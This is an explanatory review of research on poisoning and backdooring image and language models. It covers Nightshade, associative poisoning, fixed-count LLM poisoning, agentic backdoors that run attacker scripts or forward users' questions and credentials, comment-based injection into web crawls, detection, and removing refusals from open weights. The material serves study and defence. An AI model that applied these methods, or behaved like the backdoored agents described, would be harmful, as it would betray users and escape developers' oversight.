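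Curators can avoid the problem by hosting the pictures themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset hosted this way, which is possible because its pictures are in the public domain. But LAION-5B is about 400 times as large, and nobody has that many public-domain pictures.

### Why a few pictures can change a concept

A checksum shows that a picture hasn't changed since the curator saw it, so it can't help if the picture was poisoned from the start. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make such pictures. They change what a generator draws for an ordinary word, such as a cat when a user asks for a dog. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no special trigger.

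The attack works because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of any one thing. LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B, has 600 million pictures, but only 0.1 per cent of the captions mention a dog and 0.049 per cent a dragon. More than 92 per cent of its concepts are each linked to fewer than 240,000 pictures. An attacker who wants to change what a model generates for "dragon" has to outweigh only the pictures of dragons and closely related things.

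The simplest method is to post mislabelled pictures, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tested this on a model they trained from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each target concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made the model draw the wrong thing 82 per cent of the time, according to human judges, and adding 1,000 raised this to 98 per cent. But a filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89 per cent of the mislabelled ones.

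Nightshade makes the poison harder to notice and more effective. The attacker selects captions that are clearly about dogs and prompts an open image generator with "a photo of a cat". They take a real photograph of a dog and, as with Glaze, change it slightly so that the open generator's encoder gives it nearly the same code as the generated cat. The picture still looks like a dog and its caption is correct, but a model trained on it learns to connect "dog" with the features of a cat. Each picture took about 94 seconds to make.

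Glaze is much weaker for poisoning, and the team needed about 800 Glaze pictures to attack a model successfully. Nightshade needs fewer because its pictures all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs vary a lot, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out.

### How much poison Nightshade needed

Besides the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues attacked three existing generators: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd. They trained each one further on 100,000 new pictures plus the poisoned ones. The four models produced the wrong concept about 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned pictures, and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200. Clean models did so less than 8 per cent of the time.

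These small numbers depend on the size of the update. For the model trained from scratch, the poison needed grew in proportion to the clean data and was about 2 per cent of the pictures related to the concept. The three existing generators had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures. At the same proportion, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisoned pictures to affect their original training, though the team didn't test this. But developers often update old models instead of starting again, and the damage can last. One model that had received 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84 per cent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

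Other work also suggests that proportions matter for image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into training sets of about 8 million and 1 million. The model trained on the larger set produced unsafe pictures 20.6 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the smaller set 26.2 per cent, in a test made up mostly of prompts designed to cause trouble. Nightshade depends on the poisoned share of a single concept's pictures, which is why an attacker can reach the proportion needed. Language models seem to behave differently, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size it tested.

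Nightshade's effects also spread to related words. With 200 poisoned pictures, SDXL failed 96 per cent of the time on the target concept, 94 per cent on its closest neighbours and 36 per cent on more distant ones. Unrelated concepts were hardly affected, with a failure rate of 5 per cent. A user therefore can't avoid the effects of a poisoned "dog" by asking for a "puppy". Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, but not for pictures in the style of Van Gogh.

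Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each made SDXL bad at almost everything. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise. But the attack took 25,000 poisoned pictures, which would be a fifth of the training data if the update included the usual 100,000 clean ones.

### Poison made for a different model

An artist who posts poisoned pictures doesn't know which generator will train on them. Shan and colleagues therefore made 200 poisoned pictures with each of their four models and tested each set on all four. The table shows how often the poisoned model drew the wrong concept.

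| Model used to make the poison | Model trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The attack's success rate never fell below 72 per cent, even though the models had different designs and training data. Hiding a generator's architecture would therefore have given its developer little protection. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) extends data poisoning to newer models that produce both text and images. Its attacker also works without access to the model's parameters, and trains the model to respond to a trigger in the prompt with a chosen logo or phrase.

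Common filters didn't stop Nightshade. Removing pictures with an unusually high training loss caught 47 per cent of the poison and discarded 10 per cent of the clean pictures. That left 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than the attack needed. Writing new captions with another model didn't help much either, because that model often recognised the dog and included it in the new caption.

LightShed did far better, detecting nearly all Nightshade pictures, and Foerster and colleagues report that it didn't flag any clean ones. LightShed learned from the public protection tools, so releasing the attack helped people defend against it. Artists may not entirely mind this, because Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way to make developers respect requests not to train on someone's work. A developer who detects and discards the pictures has done what the artist asked.

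### Changing how often two features occur together

Nightshade makes a generator produce visibly wrong pictures, so users will eventually notice. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack in which each picture looks normal but the collection as a whole is misleading. This matters when researchers generate artificial data, perhaps because the real medical records are private.

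Suppose a training set contains 100 scans, half from women and half from men, and 40 per cent of each group have a disease. The attacker replaces ten scans of women who have the disease with scans of healthy women, and ten scans of healthy men with scans of men who have the disease.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 20 → 10 | 20 → 30 | 40 |
| No disease | 30 → 40 | 30 → 20 | 60 |
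| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The totals stay the same, so someone who counts the women or the cases of disease finds nothing wrong. But the disease now appears in 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. A generator that learns this pattern will pass it on to anyone who studies its output.

In general, let a, b, c and d be the shares of pictures with neither feature, only the second, only the first, and both. The attack changes them to:

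a + ε, b − ε, c − ε, d + ε

Each row and column of the table gains ε in one cell and loses it in the other. Mohus and colleagues measure the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. In the example, ε is 0.10 and the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41. A checker would have to compare pairs of features to find the change, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

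The team tested the attack on small celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset and small food pictures from Recipe1M. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned versions of each generator and used classifiers to identify the features in the output.

| Features | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
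| Open mouth and lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract and baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six changes were statistically significant, though the one for olive oil and eggs was tiny. The frequency of each separate feature didn't change significantly. The effect on picture quality was less well hidden than the paper's summary suggests, because FID differed significantly for both CelebA attacks on Diffusion-GAN. Mohus and colleagues argue that a real victim would have no clean model for comparison.

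The attack needs far more data than Nightshade. To leave only men with high cheekbones among the men in the training data, the plan was to replace 70,170 of the 121,599 pictures, or 58 per cent. The replacements came from a test set of about 40,500 pictures, so many would have been duplicates, which a trainer might notice. In a separate experiment with open mouths and lipstick, the effect became significant once the attacker controlled more than about 10 per cent of the data.

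Mohus and colleagues suggest that defenders measure the correlation between every pair of labelled features and investigate extreme correlations. But many datasets have no such labels, and some genuine correlations will be stronger than the planted ones. A small trusted dataset or an expert could help tell the two kinds apart.

### Whether to keep the data sources secret

None of these attackers needed to know the target's architecture or weights.

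| Attack | Needs the dataset list? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsed domains | Yes | Money for the domains |
| Wikipedia edits | No | The snapshot schedule |
| Nightshade | No | An open image generator |
| Associative poisoning | Yes, with the pictures | Control of a large share of the data |

Keeping data sources secret would be most effective against attackers who buy lapsed domains, because without a list of sources they would have to guess which old websites a developer will visit. It would be less effective against Nightshade, because artists already don't know which sites a developer will use. They can post their altered pictures widely and hope that a few dozen get through.

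The list is also of limited use to a poisoner. Someone who spent $1,000 on domains in LAION-400M would control about 0.05 per cent of its pictures, and probably a similar share of its dog pictures. That is well below the 2 per cent that Nightshade needed in training from scratch and the 10 per cent needed for associative poisoning. The attacker could do better by finding lapsed websites devoted to one subject, or by waiting for a small update. An associative poisoner would more realistically publish a tainted dataset and wait for someone to use it.

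Outsiders have also used published lists to find harmful or private material in training data. In December 2023, Thiel found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. The maintainers withdrew the dataset and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. People have also used LAION's search tool to look for pictures of themselves. One person found their own medical records, and a member of LAION replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Outsiders can't make these checks on closed datasets, which Friedrich and colleagues name as one of the main obstacles to studying how training data leads to unsafe pictures.

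Developers can also wait to publish a list until they have finished downloading the pictures. Anyone who buys a domain on the list after that can't change the pictures the developer already has. Other people who download from the list could still be at risk, so it should include checksums. Carlini and colleagues also propose a public log of every address, caption and checksum. Anyone could then confirm that they had the same list as everyone else, and help find expired addresses before an attacker buys them.

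## Poisoning language models with a fixed number of documents

Nightshade's pictures had to make up a certain share of a concept's training data, and researchers long assumed that poisoned text had to make up a certain share of a language model's. When they studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the text. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 per cent. If attackers needed that much, large models would be very hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have to supply 15 billion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

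Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They found that the success of a simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

### The pretraining experiments

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. It trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

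The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

The team measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuation by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse and the attack had worked.

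The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The table shows how small a share of the data 250 documents made up, and how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach 0.1 per cent.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half the usual data) | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
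| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

About one token in 620,000 was poisoned in the largest model's training data. The share was 22 times as high in the 600-million-parameter model's usual data, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

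### Checks on ratio, order and fine-tuning

The team also tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint its developers had saved halfway through. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent across the runs, but the attack had similar success rates in runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

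A model updates its weights after each batch, a group of examples that it processes together. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned text, but they left this for later work. The stage of training made little difference. Copies of Pythia from a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end all learned the backdoor within four fully poisoned batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,000 poisoned examples, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every training setup.

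Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and a hundredfold increase in the data made little difference. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

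success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this formula, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for any given success rate by only about five. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data.

The learning rate had a much larger effect. When the team cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered, because if all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

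### Why the amount of clean data matters so little

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of scale may offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. If dilution were strong, extra clean data would weaken the attack on a model of fixed size. The two smaller models showed little sign of this even when the amount of training data varied fourfold. Dilution may be weak, perhaps because clean text almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't train the model to ignore it.

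Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help the attacker. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

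Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, let a be the effect of the task on the model's tendency to use German, and b the effect of the name. Every poisoned example includes both the task and the name, so training on them establishes only that a + b = 1, and the model tends to attribute the German to the task. The clean examples include the task but not the name or any German, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1. Michael's name then makes the model use German even in an unrelated conversation.

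The experiment shows that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, but the effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. These made up about 5 per cent of the data, far more than in the pretraining attack, so the experiment doesn't explain the figure of 250.

The percentage of training data that is poisoned does matter to an attacker who only wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text and measured the model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share.

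### More harmful behaviour needs more poison

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly's largest model was also only about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without altering the model again.

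The team used poison documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. These worked much better than fake conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. The team also compared two triggers: a rare string of Japanese punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, and any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might already exist on the target company's machines.

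The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rows with 0.1 per cent poison are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 51.9% |
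| 0.6 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

On a single attempt, the success rate in the first row was 50.9 per cent. The team tried 250 documents in five settings, and none of the agents ever produced the command. But these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so they contained much less text than Souly's 250. The 2,500 documents in the table are a fairer comparison, since they had slightly more text than Souly's 250. They worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

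It is unclear whether this backdoor's success depends on a fixed number of documents. The same 50,000 documents succeeded far more often with the 1.7-billion-parameter model than with the larger one, where they made up a smaller share of the training data. That difference could be chance, because three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, all at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, had success rates ranging from 24 to 84 per cent.

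A small number of poisoned examples can cause harm more easily in fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. In *PoisonForge* (2026), attacks using ten poisoned examples, or 1 per cent of the training set, succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time on average across 12 models.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

Alignment training, which comes after pretraining, could also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this training for their German backdoor by training models on examples of German questions answered in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and on Pythia, 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero.

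Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training is mixed. Yiming Zhang's team found that gibberish backdoors survived it but jailbreak backdoors mostly didn't. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Claude models and found that the backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived later training on clean data almost unchanged. With the file-path trigger, its success rate in the largest model was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning.

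Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that larger models retained less of the poison. They made models favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. This may differ from the backdoor result because the bias had no trigger, so ordinary instructions could weaken it, whereas clean instructions rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Neither study tested this explanation, and all the models were small.

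Reinforcement learning on clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would send users' questions to an attacker's server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did so at most 0.2 per cent of the time. After it, Haiku forwarded about 98 per cent of its training questions and 13 per cent of questions from unfamiliar datasets. The server returned good answers, so the models earned a higher reward by sending it questions than by answering unaided, and they learned to do so more often.

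An attacker could use this to collect private questions from users. The attack requires the model to have internet access during training, and it failed on Qwen when the poison made up only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data. Still, a developer can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor.

### Getting documents into the training set

An attacker's documents also have to reach the training data. The attacker could buy lapsed domains, as in the attack on image datasets, or post comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments would end up in the training data. To avoid disturbing real sites, they put their text into stored copies of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

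They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed a set of filters based on Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of the 190,000 have no comments, so by the same figures an attacker who skipped those would need only about 6,300 posts. Graf and colleagues consider this volume achievable with automated commenting.

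The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain 3 per cent as much poisoned text as Souly's 250 documents. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports on anti-AI activists who want to corrupt the data that models learn from.

### What the attacker needs to know

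None of these pretraining attacks required the target's weights or architecture. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker also didn't know the tokenizer, the clean data or the format of the agent's conversations. They wrote fake conversations in 32 public formats and left out the one that their agent would use.

The attacker has to guess what the developer will scrape, but the guess is easy. Common Crawl supplied 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open datasets. Keeping the source list secret would therefore give a developer little protection against someone who posts widely. Secrecy would help more with smaller sources, because an attacker who knew that a developer relied on a particular forum could concentrate on it instead of trying 190,000 pages.

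Filter rules are more useful to an attacker. Anyone can download the filters for Dolma 3 and test a page before posting on it. Only 5.5 per cent of the extracted pages passed them, so an attacker who picked those pages in advance might need only about one-eighteenth as many posts. The wording of the comment seems to matter less, since pages with real comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. Keeping the rules secret would make the attack harder but wouldn't prevent it, because an attacker who didn't know them could still succeed by posting more.

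### Filtering, provenance and detection

Filters have to be nearly perfect if a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach a filter that catches 95 per cent of them, 250 get through. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false claims meaningfully intact. Hu and colleagues' prose documents would also be hard to filter, particularly with the file-path trigger, because they contain no strange strings or fake conversations.

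A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone. This could give false reassurance, because Michael's lists had no visible effect in the experiment until the team added clean ones.

Hu and colleagues also discuss using provenance, which means tracking where text came from, preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the poison and would still work if attackers knew about it. But a model trained this way would learn less from the open web, which also supplies much of its useful text.

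Ordinary tests of a finished model are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3. Lai and colleagues checked 409 samples from Haiku's training with Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content. It flagged 13, but none involved the attacker's server. Only one of an auditing model's 22 flags was correct. The team thought a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the attack.

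People who have a model's weights can search them for a backdoor trigger, which is useful when they download a model that someone may have tampered with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to do this without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the ranking rule can train the model to defeat it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still did in some individual parts of the network.

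*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which finds text similar to the trigger. When the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does, because nobody can guarantee clean data. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment and require a person's approval for risky commands. The check has to cover actions as well as replies. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoored agent sends out the user's credentials whenever the system date is in 2026, without changing its visible reply.

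## What a fully open model gives attackers and defenders

Someone who can download a model's weights can search them for a backdoor, but can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that also publishes the training data and code gives both attackers and defenders more information. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg and colleagues conclude that this much openness in a language model currently favours attackers who want harmful output and does little to help users detect a poisoned model, although many people believe openness makes ordinary software more secure.

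The paper reviews earlier research and contains no new measurements. Its claims about particular attacks are based on other teams' experiments, but its assessment of the overall balance is based on the authors' own reasoning. The authors call for research to measure how much risk each published component adds.

### What counts as open

Zingg and colleagues consider the weights, the training data and the pipeline. The data includes everything used at each stage of training, from web pages to examples written by other models. A developer may leave out a small part, or publish web addresses instead of files, as long as outsiders could rebuild most of the collection. The pipeline is the code, with its documentation, used to filter the data and to train, test and run the model.

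| Weights | Data | Pipeline | Examples in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Closed | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Open | Closed | Closed | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zamba2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA |
| Open | Open | Open | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 |

They found no notable model with open data or an open pipeline but closed weights.

A fully open language model is harder to check than open-source software. The usual case for openness is that if enough people read a program's source code, someone will notice each bug. Readers can also rebuild the program from the code and check that the result matches the published version bit by bit. But nobody can read trillions of training tokens closely, and readers can't tell from the weights how the model will behave. Training usually gives slightly different weights each time, even with the same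 data and code, and few organisations could afford to repeat it. Users therefore have to trust the developer that the published data and pipeline produced the published weights.

### Training data

Several studies have found that harmful requests succeed more often in languages that make up little of a model's training data. The model may have had enough training in such a language to answer a request but not enough to detect that it is harmful. Zingg and colleagues infer that an attacker could use open data to find the languages with the least safety training. The advantage is probably small, because an attacker could also find these languages by trying a few dozen. Defenders can use the same data to decide which languages need more safety examples. Earlier work found that adding such examples reduces the problem.

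Open data also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. If they find the questions from a standard test in the training set, they know a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability. They are much less likely to find poisoned data, since a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model and an attacker can disguise them. Even if they found some, they couldn't easily tell whether the developer had planted it or collected it from the web by accident.

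Some open datasets contain text from closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. NVIDIA's Nemotron, for example, learned mathematics and coding largely from answers other models wrote. A model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training data, so a fully open model may have biases its developer doesn't know about.

### The training pipeline

An attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can write poisoned documents that pass the filters. Zingg and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers did this. There is also some evidence that access to a model's guardrails, the checks on its inputs and outputs, makes attacks more successful.

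Defenders benefit because most of the pipeline is ordinary code that people can review in the usual way. Researchers have found malicious loading scripts packaged with models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Reviewers could also catch an unusual kind of poisoning in which the attacker changes only the order of the training examples.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to limit what a dishonest developer could do. The developer would first publish a hash of its dataset, then use random numbers from a public source to choose which examples to train on and in what order. A developer who couldn't control the selection might have to plant more poisoned examples, which would be easier to find. Nobody has shown that this works in practice, and users would still need proof that the developer trained on the selected examples.

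### What the weights add

An attacker who has the weights can compute gradients, and Zingg and colleagues cite studies in which attacks that used the weights outperformed the best attacks without them. But in Ehghaghi and colleagues' cost comparison, the gradient attack was the most expensive.

Private testing may be more useful to an attacker. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can try any number of prompts without an account. No provider can limit how quickly they send prompts, notice a suspicious pattern or ban them, and a prompt that works once will keep working. Some of these attacks also work on closed models.

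Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model. This removes the need for a clever prompt, because the altered model simply answers.

### How little retraining removes safeguards

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters in *TamperBench*. They tried nine ways of altering each model, with 40 settings for each. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth.

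This last condition matters because a damaged model can comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker. When the team ignored this condition, one version of Qwen3-8B became very compliant, but its accuracy on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

With the condition in place, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on every model. For ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test on two larger models, using only 64 training examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

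Dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current safety training, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. People can also weaken the safeguards by accident. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless data did this, though much less than a deliberate attack did.

Larger models lose more protection when someone removes their safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They multiplied each model's accuracy on weapons-related questions by the share of dangerous requests it would answer. The safety gap is how much this product changes when someone removes the safeguards.

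Dombrowski and colleagues found that retraining a model to remove its safeguards increases its harmful capability more when the model is larger. Suppose a small model gets 40 per cent of questions right and a large one 70 per cent, and retraining makes each answer 90 per cent of dangerous requests instead of 10. The share of dangerous requests answered correctly rises from 4 to 36 per cent for the small model, an increase of 32 percentage points, and from 7 to 63 per cent for the large one, an increase of 56. The increase is greater for the large model because removing its refusals exposes more knowledge. For the Llama models, removing the safeguards took only 51 training examples.

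Their measure is rough. The knowledge questions are harmless and multiple-choice, and a model that answers them well may not be able to guide someone through a dangerous project.

Many people don't need to do the retraining themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Abliteration removes the refusal direction from the weights and requires no training. In a pilot study, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on such models.

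Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. The British and American AI institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model's limited ability offered more protection than its refusals did, since it failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights.

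### Testing a model as an attacker would alter it

A developer that plans to publish weights therefore learns little from testing only the version it intends to release. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this training, in which the models used web browsing for biology tasks and coding tools for hacking competitions.

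The altered models did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the risk level OpenAI classified as High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

This kind of test gives a more realistic estimate of what an attacker could do with the methods and tools available at the time, but the weights stay in circulation as those methods and tools improve. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model's original training limits what fine-tuning can add. Even so, someone can connect an old model to new search or hacking tools without changing its weights.

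### Why nobody can recall or patch a released copy

If a developer finds a flaw in a closed model, it can change the service for everyone at once. With an open model, it can stop offering the download and publish a safer version. UK AISI thinks this can slow the spread of a dangerous model, particularly if the replacement is good enough to make the old one obsolete. But neither step affects copies that people already have.

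Old copies of ordinary software also remain available after a patch, but users have a reason to update because a flaw usually puts them at risk. A person who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack on someone else has no such reason. Honest users who install the patch don't protect the victim, because the attacker keeps the old version.

Even willing users may find the patch hard to apply, because many run models that other people have altered, and an update to the original may not fit. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. That paper and *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) propose ways to restore a fine-tuned model's refusals without further training. The second takes the refusal direction from the original model and adds it to the altered one, which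 is roughly abliteration in reverse. These repairs could help a company that weakened its model by accident, but someone who removed the refusals on purpose won't use them.

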